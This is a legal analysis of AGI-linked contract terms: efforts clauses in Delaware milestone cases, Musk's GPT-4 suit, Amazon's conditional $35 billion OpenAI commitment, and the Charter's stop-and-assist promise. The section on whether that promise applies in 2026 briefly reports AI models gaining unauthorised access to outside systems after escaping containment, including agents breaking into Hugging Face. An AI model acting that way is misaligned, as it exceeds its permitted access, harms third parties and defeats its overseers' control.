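Most of the award against Johnson & Johnson survived because it did not depend on the implied covenant. The company had promised commercially reasonable efforts, defined by its usual practice for "priority medical device products" of similar potential. The Supreme Court held that it could not give the milestones lower priority whenever they conflicted with other business concerns. The court also upheld a finding of fraud over a false statement by the company's chief executive. The Court of Chancery entered the final agreed judgment on 26 January 2026,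 for about $811 million according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis.

Efforts clauses exist because a buyer that controls the product after the sale, and owes money if it succeeds, has a reason to stall. Alexion had promised to pursue Syntimmune's milestones for seven years with the efforts a similar company would use. AstraZeneca, which had promised $500 million in recurring savings, bought Alexion in July 2021, and Alexion ended the drug programme that December. An outside immunologist hired by Alexion had just advised that the evidence was good enough to continue. Zurn found that Alexion had broken its promise.

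In June 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery then used expected value to calculate damages for the unreached milestones, weighting each payment by the chance that Alexion would have reached the milestone if it had continued the programme. A $100 million payment with a 20% chance of success, for example, would be worth $20 million. Goodwin (2025) reports that damages exceeded $180 million, and that Alexion had cut its internal estimate of the drug's chances in one disease from 30% to 10% before it ended the programme. In another case, in March 2026, the same court ruled that the drug company Astellas did not owe $115 million in milestone payments, according to Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026).

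Efforts clauses guard against delay, so one would not have helped Microsoft, which had more to fear from a hasty declaration of AGI.

The party that runs the tests also controls much of the evidence. In its 2022 trial report, Alexion reported "no impact" on drug concentrations or IgG levels, almost the wording of the disputed criterion. In May 2023, during the lawsuit, it issued a revised report that changed only that phrase, to "no reduction". Zurn had both versions and could compare them with the company's emails from the time. A court judging an AGI claim would also depend on the developer's test results and internal messages.

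### Experts, arbitrators and courts

The parties can instead give the question to an outside expert. The leading Delaware decision is *Penton v. Informa* (2018), in which the Court of Chancery considered a merger agreement that sent certain disputes to an accounting firm acting as an expert and not as an arbitrator. Such an expert ordinarily settles a specific question of fact in their field, while the court decides legal questions, including what the contract means. If the contract makes the expert's finding final, a court will not usually redo the work, but it can still review whether the expert answered the right question and acted honestly.

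A company's contract can give an expert the power to interpret the contract as well as to find facts, and the expert need not be independent of the company. In *Terrell v. Kiromic*, a former director claimed stock options under an agreement that sent disputes about its interpretation to a committee of the company's own board, whose decision would be final. The Court of Chancery treated this as an expert determination, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed in 2023.

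This distinction would have mattered for the expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to in October 2025. A panel of experts is well placed to decide questions of fact, such as whether a system reads X-rays better than radiologists do. But whether "economically valuable work" includes nursing and building depends on what the contract means. Unless the agreement also gave the panel that question, either company could have asked a court to answer it before the panel reached a verdict.

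Much like a judge, an arbitrator hears both sides, decides what the contract means and finds the facts. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can set aside an arbitrator's decision for corruption, evident bias or exceeding their powers, but not merely because the arbitrator misread the contract. Arbitration is also usually private, so the public might never learn why an arbitrator decided that a system was or was not AGI.

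If the contract names no decider, the court answers every question itself, as it did for Syntimmune's milestone, which is thorough but slow. Alexion's $130 million payment fell due on 6 October 2022, and Zurn ruled that Alexion owed it in September 2024. Zurn was still deciding how to calculate the interest in a letter of 3 August 2026 (*Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, Zurn 2026), having awarded Alexion about $12 million over the quality of the drug supplies it had bought. The parties were still settling the terms of the final judgment, which an appeal ordinarily has to wait for. A case this slow would have outlasted the three years of payments to Microsoft affected by the January 2028 AGI declaration in the earlier illustration.

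### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, asked a court to decide whether the company had already built AGI. In *Musk v. Altman* (Musk, 2024), filed in the San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024, he alleged that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. This case is separate from his later federal case of the same name.

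Musk offered three kinds of evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI. He cited GPT-4's exam results: the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE (a test for graduate school applicants) and 77% on an advanced exam for sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Finally, he cited press reports about Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project that he thought had an even stronger claim to be AGI.

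He asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and outside the licence, and to rule the same about Q* and OpenAI's other next-generation language models. He also asked for orders putting these rulings into effect, an order that OpenAI keep making its research public, and the return of money OpenAI had received through the conduct he complained of.

The evidence did not fit the definition that Musk quoted from OpenAI's website, which was nearly identical to the 2019 contract's. Exams may predict how well someone will do a job, but they are not work. Musk claimed that GPT-4 was better than humans at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", but the definition requires a system to outperform them at most such work, and a system could beat people at hundreds of tasks while losing at thousands. The complaint barely addressed whether GPT-4 was "highly autonomous", which the definition also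 requires. In 2024 Microsoft could also have pointed to the word "incomplete" in its researchers' sentence.

A bigger obstacle was that, according to the complaint itself, OpenAI's board had the power to determine whether AGI had been reached. Musk argued that after the directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Altman and Microsoft forced most of them out and replaced them with people who had less expertise in AI. He said the new board would therefore have "every reason to delay ever making a finding" of AGI. This is a serious argument about good faith, and Microsoft's observer seat on the board strengthened it. But under the licence, OpenAI and Microsoft owed good faith to each other, and neither was complaining. Musk sued over a separate "Founding Agreement" that he said he had made with Altman and Brockman in 2015, so a court would have had to find that this agreement existed before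 it considered the licence.

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's suit "frivolous" and "incoherent". Musk withdrew it on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the state court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. He withdrew it without prejudice, which left him free to sue again. His later federal case relied heavily on the law of charitable trusts.

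### GPT-6 Astra and the words of the definition

By September 2026, anyone making Musk's argument would have had much better evidence. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, published the model's results the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%.

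Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model sees. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which used features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information it works from. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models, and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

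The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, objected in the title of its report, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión (2026). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French technology magazine Alliancy (2026). The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has put AGI about a decade away.

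Some of these objections would matter little in a dispute over the Charter's definition, under which AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition concerns performance, not how a system is built, so a language model that did most jobs better than people would meet the test even if LeCun is right that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. The ARC-AGI-3 scores would not settle much either. Solving puzzles is not paid work, and a score of 99.9% is hard to describe as outperforming people who can solve every environment. Alexion was bound to use IgG because its contract named IgG as the measure, but the Charter names no benchmark.

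A panel would first have to decide what counts as "economically valuable work", because it could not choose its tests until then. The ordinary meaning includes cleaning, nursing and construction. OpenAI could argue that a definition written for software must be about work that software can do, but the Charter contains no such limit. The meaning of "most" depends on the same decision and on whether the panel counts tasks, jobs or wages.

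Suppose that an economy pays $60 billion a year for desk work and $40 billion for physical work. An AI system outperforms people at desk work worth $42 billion and at no physical work. In the table, work is measured by wages, and "most" means more than half. In the last two rows, competition from AI has halved the price of the work that the system does better, from $42 billion to $21 billion.

| Work that counts | Prices used | Share the system does better | Result |
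|---|---|---|---|
| All paid work | Before AI competition | 42% | Not AGI |
| Desk work only | Before AI competition | 70% | AGI |
| All paid work | After AI competition | 27% | Not AGI |
| Desk work only | After AI competition | 54% | AGI, narrowly |

The panel would then have to decide what a "system" is, because the software around the model accounts for the 37-point difference between Astra's two scores. In ordinary usage a system includes that software, which favours the higher score. Someone relying on that score would still have to show that the software helps with real work as much as it helps with puzzles.

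The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. As Musk reported it, GPT-4 scored higher on the bar exam than about nine in ten candidates but lower than the best, so a panel could find either that it had outperformed humans or that it had not. A panel might also have to decide whether a system outperforms a person if its work is slightly worse but costs a hundredth as much. An employer might think so, although most readers would probably take "outperform" to refer to quality.

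As of September 2026, the evidence for a finding of AGI is weakest on the "highly autonomous" requirement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. People also supervise each other at work, so a panel could not require that the system never need help. It might compare the system with a competent employee, who can usually finish a day's task without a manager stepping in.

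A court applying the ordinary meaning of the Charter's words in September 2026 would probably have found that Astra was not AGI, mainly because it fell short on physical work and relied too much on human help. OpenAI's board would have had more discretion under the original clause. It could have limited the definition to desk work and compared Astra with average workers, and Microsoft would then have had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

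## Can a milestone release investment money, and what does Amazon's letter to OpenAI show?

The AGI clause would have taken rights away from Microsoft. A milestone can also oblige an investor to pay. Investors in young companies often pay in stages, called tranches, and hold back the later ones until the company reaches a milestone. Alexion's purchase of Syntimmune worked in a similar way.

Amazon agreed to such an arrangement with OpenAI on 27 February 2026, as part of a $50 billion investment. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice that US-listed companies file about major events, the first $15 billion was due on 31 March, subject to closing conditions. A separate letter agreement covered the other $35 billion, and its terms appear in Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), attached to the notice.

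### Three routes to a purchase

In the letter, a subsidiary of Amazon promised to buy 50,895,254 shares of OpenAI's Series C preferred stock for $34,999,999,447.98, or about $687.69 a share, and the parent company guaranteed the payment. The share price was fixed for the life of the letter, apart from adjustments for events such as share splits. Three events could lead to a purchase.

| Route | What starts it | When Amazon buys | How much |
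|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's choice, section 1.3(i) | Amazon gives notice, at any time before a listing | On the sixth business day after its notice, though OpenAI can usually delay up to 20 more for regulatory reasons | Any part of the shares |
| Milestone, section 1.3(ii) | A "Mandatory Funding Event", which OpenAI must report within 2 business days | 5 business days after Amazon receives the report | All remaining shares |
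| Stock-market listing, section 1.3(iii) | OpenAI gives notice that it plans to list | 4 weeks after that notice or 5 business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later | All remaining shares |

In effect, Amazon had an option to buy shares, and OpenAI had a conditional right to make Amazon buy them. If OpenAI's shares had risen to $900, Amazon could have paid $35 billion for shares worth $45.8 billion, so it would have had little reason to contest a milestone. At $500, the same shares would have been worth only $25.4 billion, and Amazon would have wanted to avoid buying them. A serious dispute over the milestone was therefore likely only if OpenAI's value had fallen.

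### Conditions and expiry

Reaching the milestone would not have been enough to release the money. The conditions in Section 2.1 also had to hold on the day of the purchase, unless Amazon waived them. OpenAI's main statements about itself had to remain accurate, it had to have kept its promises, and its chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify both. Any necessary regulatory approvals had to be in place, and OpenAI could not be insolvent. Amazon removed three other conditions from the public version, one headed "Specified Event(s)" and two headed "Commercial Agreements".

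Another condition was that OpenAI had not signed an agreement to sell itself. Amazon could waive this condition, so it could have refused to buy shares if OpenAI was being sold at a low price, or bought them up to two business days before the sale if the price was high.

The commitment would have expired at the end of 2028 at the latest. It would have ended earlier if either side had validly terminated the joint collaboration agreement, under which Amazon's cloud business offers services that use OpenAI's models. GeekWire notes that the companies did not publish that agreement, so outsiders do not know how it could end. OpenAI could have lost the $35 billion because of a commercial dispute, even if it was close to reaching the milestone. The commitment would also have lapsed 12 months after a listing if a Specified Event had begun before the listing and was still continuing.

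### Who could enforce or change the letter

If Amazon had refused to buy, OpenAI could have asked Delaware's Court of Chancery for specific performance, an order that makes a party do what it promised. The companies chose Delaware law, gave up their right to a jury and agreed not to argue that damages would be an adequate substitute for such an order. The right to seek an order mattered because OpenAI needed cash. In the $500 example, an order would have brought in the full $35 billion, while ordinary damages would have been roughly $9.6 billion, the difference between the price and the value of the shares.

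The letter capped either side's monetary liability at the part of the commitment Amazon had not yet paid on the date of the breach, except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct. OpenAI also could not recover lost profits. Under the letter, both companies count as its drafters, so neither could ask a judge to interpret an unclear milestone against the other for having written it.

Amazon and OpenAI could amend any term of the letter, including the milestone, by written consent. Nobody else could enforce it, including the public and the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI but did not sign. Amazon would have had to report an amendment only if it was material to its own shareholders.

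### The missing definition

Amazon removed the definition of "Mandatory Funding Event" from the public version of the letter. It also removed the end of the sentence that requires it to buy all the remaining shares after such an event, and the missing words may have qualified that requirement. OpenAI had to give notice of the event, so it would have made the first judgement about whether the event had happened. The missing definition may have given the final decision to someone else.

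US securities rules require listed companies to file their material contracts, but let them redact terms that are not material and that they treat as private. Since 2019 companies have not needed the Securities and Exchange Commission's permission to do this, although its staff can ask to see the full text. Materiality depends on what matters to the filing company's investors, and $35 billion is only about 1% of Amazon's market value. Amazon's shareholders could learn the maximum the company might have to pay and the latest payment date, which is most of what they needed.

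Under the rule, it does not matter whether other people have an interest in the milestone. If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI and Amazon had agreed on a test for a major event in the history of technology, and the public could not read that test. OpenAI had no filing duty of its own because its shares were not listed. If it listed them, it would have to file its material contracts, but it could use the same exemption.

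### Was the milestone AGI?

Two days before the signing, while the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Manila Times' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). The final letter did include a public listing as a trigger, which makes the rest of the report more credible, though the companies could have changed the milestone in the last two days.

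On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a signal that Amazon's deal had no AGI clause. But Altman ruled out only new deals that end at AGI, so his remark would still be true if Amazon had to pay $35 billion when OpenAI reached AGI.

The letter's short deadlines are some evidence that AGI is not the condition for payment. Notice within two business days and payment within five are easier to arrange for an event that both sides can date precisely, such as reaching a revenue target. OpenAI and Microsoft had wanted an expert panel to verify AGI, and a panel could hardly have finished in a week. However, the missing definition could have counted AGI as reached only once a panel confirmed it, or defined AGI by a financial measure like the reported $100 billion profit test. OpenAI announced that the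 $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", which suggests that the companies expected to meet the conditions fairly soon.

The milestone could therefore plausibly be AGI, but the companies have not confirmed this. It may also have had several parts, because Amazon told its shareholders about "specified milestones" in the plural.

A deal that releases money when AGI is declared creates different incentives from one that ends rights or payments. Under the Microsoft clause, Microsoft would have lost rights or payments after a declaration, whether or not it was honest. Amazon would have received shares for its money, at a price set before the declaration. If OpenAI really had built AGI, those shares would probably have been worth more than Amazon paid. Amazon's main worry would have been that OpenAI might declare AGI too early if it was short of cash.

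If Amazon's milestone was AGI, then for two months in early 2026 OpenAI stood to gain under both contracts by declaring AGI sooner. A declaration could have brought in $35 billion from Amazon and, if the expert panel agreed, ended the revenue share with Microsoft. The two contracts may have defined AGI differently, but OpenAI would have struggled to explain publicly why it had reached AGI under one and not the other.

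A trigger that releases money when a company reaches AGI also does less for the public than the original Microsoft clause, which at least kept AGI from one commercial partner. None of the terms Amazon made public would have restricted what OpenAI did with AGI, and the payment would have given OpenAI more money to expand.

### How Amazon paid, and whether OpenAI met the milestone

Amazon (2026) recorded in its quarterly report for January to March that it had paid the first $15 billion and was still committed to the other $35 billion. The report, filed on 30 April, mentions an investment in Anthropic made after 31 March but no new payment to OpenAI, so the next payment probably came in May or June.

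Amazon's next quarterly report came out on 31 July. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026), Amazon had paid $13.7 billion of the commitment in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. It did not explain why, and OpenAI had not gone public.

The split suggests that the milestone did not trigger the second-quarter payment. A Mandatory Funding Event would normally have required Amazon to buy every remaining share within about seven business days. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, relaying a Financial Times report, puts the last payment in the final week of July, at least nearly four weeks after the $13.7 billion. The simplest explanation is that Amazon used its option to buy any part of the shares at any time.

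Other explanations are consistent with the letter. If the law let Amazon buy only some of the shares, for example because a regulator had not finished a review, Amazon had to buy those and leave the rest until later, so a milestone followed by a partial approval would have produced two payments. The companies could also have agreed on different dates or rewritten the terms.

The July payment is harder to interpret on its own. It covered all the remaining shares, as the milestone route requires, so Amazon could have bought the first part voluntarily and the rest because OpenAI had met the milestone. Neither company has announced anything that supports this. The listing trigger is also unlikely to explain the payment, because it required OpenAI to file a public registration statement first, and the press accounts mention none. The Financial Times expected a listing in 2027.

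The Financial Times also reported that the conditions had not been met when Amazon paid. Its sources said that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. The new contract ended Microsoft's exclusivity, and the next day Amazon said it could offer OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, as reported in Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026). On this account, Amazon released the money because of OpenAI's new commercial freedom rather than a capability milestone.

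Amazon had several reasons to pay early. OpenAI needed money to train models, partly on Amazon's chips, and a listing would have forced Amazon to buy the shares anyway. Amazon probably wasn't seeking a quick profit, because it expects a lock-up, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost. A lock-up is a period after a listing when existing investors cannot sell.

Because Amazon had an option to buy, its payment was poor evidence of progress in AI. A reader who knew only that the money depended on AGI or a listing, and that OpenAI had not listed, might have wrongly concluded in July that OpenAI had reached AGI. Amazon could have corrected that impression in one sentence, but it had no duty to say on what basis it had paid.

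Amazon's newer arrangement with Anthropic depends on deliveries of computing capacity, which are easier to measure. After March 2026, Amazon agreed to make up to $20 billion available to Anthropic. The amount starts at zero and rises as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of capacity. Both companies can check how much has arrived. The weakness is that Amazon controls the deliveries, so it has some control over how quickly its obligation grows.

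### Money that depended on OpenAI's legal form

Before the Amazon letter, OpenAI had accepted investment that depended on a change in its corporate structure. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, and press reports at the time said that investors could turn their stakes into debt if OpenAI did not complete a restructuring within two years. The investors wanted ordinary shares without a cap on returns.

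This was a serious threat because a company has to repay debt but not ordinary shares. OpenAI was losing money and spending what it raised on computing, so it would have struggled to repay billions of dollars of new debt. Even if the investors didn't want to bankrupt it, they could have demanded better terms in exchange for waiting.

In 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, disclosed that its investment of up to $40 billion would fall to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December. SoftBank could therefore have withheld money that OpenAI was counting on, whereas the 2024 investors could have made OpenAI pay for money it had already spent.

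Corporate form is a much clearer condition than AGI. A company files its certificate of incorporation with the state, so investors can check without an expert whether it has restructured. OpenAI had to complete the restructuring to meet this condition, whereas it might have tried to meet an AGI condition with an announcement. Restructuring required Microsoft's consent and agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and all three could use OpenAI's deadline to bargain for concessions.

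The conditions also affected how the nonprofit's directors could think about their duty to the mission. If refusing to restructure would cost OpenAI billions of dollars, they could reasonably argue that refusing would also harm the mission, because OpenAI would fall behind developers it considered less careful. The investors could strengthen this argument through the conditions alone, without any power over the board.

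The pressure had limits, since the restructured company stayed under the nonprofit's control. The investors' deadlines seem to have mattered more to whether and when OpenAI restructured, and the attorneys general more to the form it took. OpenAI finished restructuring nine weeks before SoftBank's deadline.

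## Is OpenAI bound by its promise to stop competing and assist a rival close to AGI?

OpenAI is probably free to ignore its commitment to stop competing with and assist a rival close to AGI, although its 2025 agreements with two attorneys general leave some room to argue otherwise. The commitment appears in the OpenAI Charter, and a rival that qualified for help would have no agreement to enforce. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, each had a contract with OpenAI and could have gone to court over the trigger in it.

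### What OpenAI promised

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It worried that the late stages of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave one example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

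OpenAI's promise follows from its mission, which it would also consider fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the promise, alongside the cap on investors' returns, as a part of the company's structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome.

The Charter gives no test for whether a project is "value-aligned" or "safety-conscious", and it does not say who would decide. The values are presumably those of OpenAI's mission, but a developer could share that mission and still be careless. OpenAI would have to judge a competitor's safety work largely from what the competitor chose to publish.

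"Before we do" is also unclear. It could apply only when a rival gets close to AGI while OpenAI is still far away, or also when both are close and the rival is likely to finish first. OpenAI's stated worry about a late-stage race supports the wider reading, which would also place a much heavier burden on the company.

The two-year trigger is only an example of what a typical condition "might be", and it applies to one project at a time. Suppose three careful rivals each have a 35% chance of building AGI within two years. If their chances are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one succeeds, but none of them meets the condition. In practice the companies use similar methods, so their chances are correlated and the true figure would be somewhere between 35% and 73%.

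OpenAI did not explain what it would stop doing. It might end its AGI research and continue to sell ChatGPT, or leave every market in which it competes with the rival. The second option would mean giving up far more revenue, since OpenAI had $50 billion in annualised revenue at the end of September 2026, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Assistance could mean money, researchers, computing capacity or the models themselves. Handing models to a rival might have violated Microsoft's exclusive rights until April 2026, when the amendment that ended the AGI clause also removed that obstacle.

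Antitrust law limits how OpenAI could carry out the promise. A company can normally leave a market on its own, but the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors not to compete without weighing its benefits. A safety motive might not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. OpenAI would face less legal risk if it stopped competing first and negotiated its help afterwards, or if it proposed a merger or joint research venture that regulators could review.

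### Does the California memorandum make the promise binding?

The commitment used to have more legal support. Under the operating agreement of OpenAI's former for-profit LLC, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025), the coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quoted this clause in a letter that May. The coalition considered adherence to the Charter legally enforceable because the nonprofit managed the LLC and the attorneys general supervised the nonprofit. It asked the attorneys general to require OpenAI to write a primary duty to both the mission and the Charter into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

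OpenAI put its mission in its certificate of incorporation but left the stop-and-assist commitment in the Charter. The remaining legal link to the Charter is paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's October 2025 memorandum, in which OpenAI agreed that the new public benefit corporation (PBC) "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

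One can read this as a duty to follow the Charter. "Will use" is a statement about future conduct, and the attorney general relied on OpenAI's statements when he agreed not to object to the restructuring. It would also be odd for him to require the company to publish principles it was free to ignore. The stronger Delaware commitment, to use the Charter's principles, supports this reading.

The narrower reading is that OpenAI promised only to publish a document, and that the rest of the sentence describes that document. Other paragraphs of the memorandum are more explicit about conduct. Paragraph 8, for example, specifies what directors must consider on safety and security. Paragraph 7 lists the actions that need the nonprofit's written approval, and paragraph 19 lists the changes that need advance notice to the attorney general, but neither list includes changing the Charter. Paragraph 4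 refers to the Charter "as published at" a web address, which could mean the 2025 text or whatever OpenAI posts there later.

California's wording better fits the reading that OpenAI need only publish the Charter, while Delaware's gives more support to a duty to follow it. Critics of OpenAI have used both readings. Not For Private Gain (2026) described the agreements in September as requiring the company to "adopt" the Charter, but its compliance table marks OpenAI compliant solely because the Charter is still online.

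Even if OpenAI has a duty to use the Charter's principles, a court would struggle to order it to assist a particular rival on terms that nobody has negotiated. A court could more plausibly require the directors to consider the commitment honestly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but the claims reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) concern unsafe testing of AI models, not the Charter.

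Paragraph 8 might matter more than paragraph 4 if the directors wanted to keep the promise. If they treated a race to AGI as a safety question, they would have to disregard the stockholders' losses and consider only the mission. That would protect a decision to stand aside but not require it, because the directors could decide that OpenAI had to keep competing to serve its mission. They could cite the Charter, which commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" so that it can influence how AGI affects society.

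### Would the trigger have applied in 2026?

Anthropic is the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first measure of success. These aims are close to OpenAI's own mission.

Anthropic would probably count as safety-conscious in the ordinary sense, but the Charter contains no standard for deciding this. Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after the company accidentally left them in an environment that failed to contain them. OpenAI could hardly reject Anthropic on that ground, however, because its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

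It is harder to show that Anthropic is close to AGI. Both companies have published claims about automating AI research, which matters because a system that can do such research might speed up its own improvement. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic announced the same month that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make that assessment. Neither announcement includes a probability of AGI, and AI research is a small part of all economically valuable work.

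The Charter's example trigger would apply in December 2026 only if a rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI by December 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a forecast in May that the news site The Decoder reported. The table compares his forecast with those from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. It also includes a prediction by Sam Altman that Not For Private Gain cites.

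| Forecaster | Event | Expected timing | Is the example trigger met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2026 | OpenAI has an internal system that he would call AGI | By the end of 2026 | No, because OpenAI would be first |
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028 | Unclear, because the event is not AGI as the Charter defines it |
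| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system | October 2032 | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for strong forecasters, if it happens before 2100 | No |

Clark's forecast is the best evidence that the trigger might be near. But a system that could build its successor would meet the trigger only if it outperformed people at most valuable work, or quickly led to one that did. The institute's event is stricter than the Charter's test in one respect, because it requires AI to beat top professionals in every such occupation, so the trigger would probably come sooner than the institute's dates suggest. Metaculus and the institute were forecasting when anyone would succeed, and a particular company's chances would be lower.

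OpenAI's promise applies only if a rival comes close to AGI "before we do", and by OpenAI's own account that condition is not met. *The Work Now Within Reach*, by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), calls GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". If she is right, no rival is ahead of OpenAI on either capability or safety. The earliest forecast for AGI, Altman's, also has OpenAI reaching it first. OpenAI would have to admit that it was losing before the commitment could apply, which would be costly while it is raising money and preparing to list its shares.

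OpenAI fell behind commercially in early 2026. Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says* reports that Anthropic began the year with three-quarters of the spending among about 120,000 companies that use the two developers' tools. By September the split was roughly even. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that in coding "we weren't really even in the conversation" at first, and credited new products for the recovery. A lead in sales does not prove that Anthropic was closer to AGI, so OpenAI did not break its promise by competing. But nothing in Brockman's account suggests that OpenAI considered whether the promise might apply.

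### OpenAI's 2026 principles

On 26 April 2026, the day before OpenAI and Microsoft announced the end of the AGI clause, OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). The five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The statement mentions neither the stop-and-assist commitment nor the Charter. The closest passage is under resilience, where Altman expects "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before OpenAI proceeds further.

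A promise to collaborate with a rival on safety is weaker than a promise to stop competing with it and assist it. OpenAI could collaborate while still competing for customers, and no stated event would oblige it to begin. But collaboration could start earlier, because it would not depend on the rival being ahead.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September with the commitment intact, so Euronews (2026) went further than the evidence when it took the new statement to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. However, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its June policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work, which again left the status of the old ones unclear. If the agreements with the attorneys general require the company to use the Charter's principles, it cannot simply replace them with Altman's five. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how,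 and why our operating principles change", but he did not explain why the new statement omits the commitment.

The change fits a broader shift in OpenAI's thinking. When OpenAI proposed dropping its profit caps in May 2025, it said they had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" (quoted in Not For Private Gain). In *People must remain in control of the future*, a joint essay published on 30 November 2026, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI favour "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", with shared safety standards so that cautious developers do not lose ground to careless ones.

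There is a reasonable case for shared standards. If OpenAI gave its researchers and computing capacity to the leading project, it would concentrate power there and leave fewer competitors to expose that project's mistakes. Shared standards could slow the race without anyone leaving it. But they work only if the other developers accept them, whereas OpenAI could stop competing without their agreement. In the same essay, OpenAI said its September pause in training and evaluation had "a real competitive cost", and complained that it often did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. The stop-and-assist commitment was meant for a company willing to give up much more.

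### The missing mission report

In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in its first annual mission report whether it still accepted the commitment and how it was preparing to carry it out. The coalition argued that the commitment distinguishes OpenAI's mission from that of an ordinary AI company.

Paragraph 17 of the California memorandum requires the for-profit company to publish, "at least annually", reports that demonstrate progress toward its mission. Claims Journal (2026) describes a yearly public report as a general duty of public benefit corporations, but Delaware's statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. The public's right to an annual report from OpenAI therefore depends on the agreements with the attorneys general.

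The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the natural deadline was late October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published the report by 4 December, and the coalition's questions remain unanswered. OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of 2026, because paragraph 17 gives no date. By contrast, paragraph 14 gave the nonprofit one year to appoint a second director who does not also sit on the for-profit board. The nonprofit did so about six weeks early, according to the critics' review *OpenAI Report Card*.

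## What became of OpenAI's mission safeguards when it restructured in 2025?

After the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit had the power to appoint the for-profit company's directors and to stop the release of a model it considered unsafe. It gave up its right to govern AGI and its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI had started as a charity, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to block the restructuring. Many of the remaining safeguards exist because the attorneys general insisted on them.

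### What the law requires of a charity

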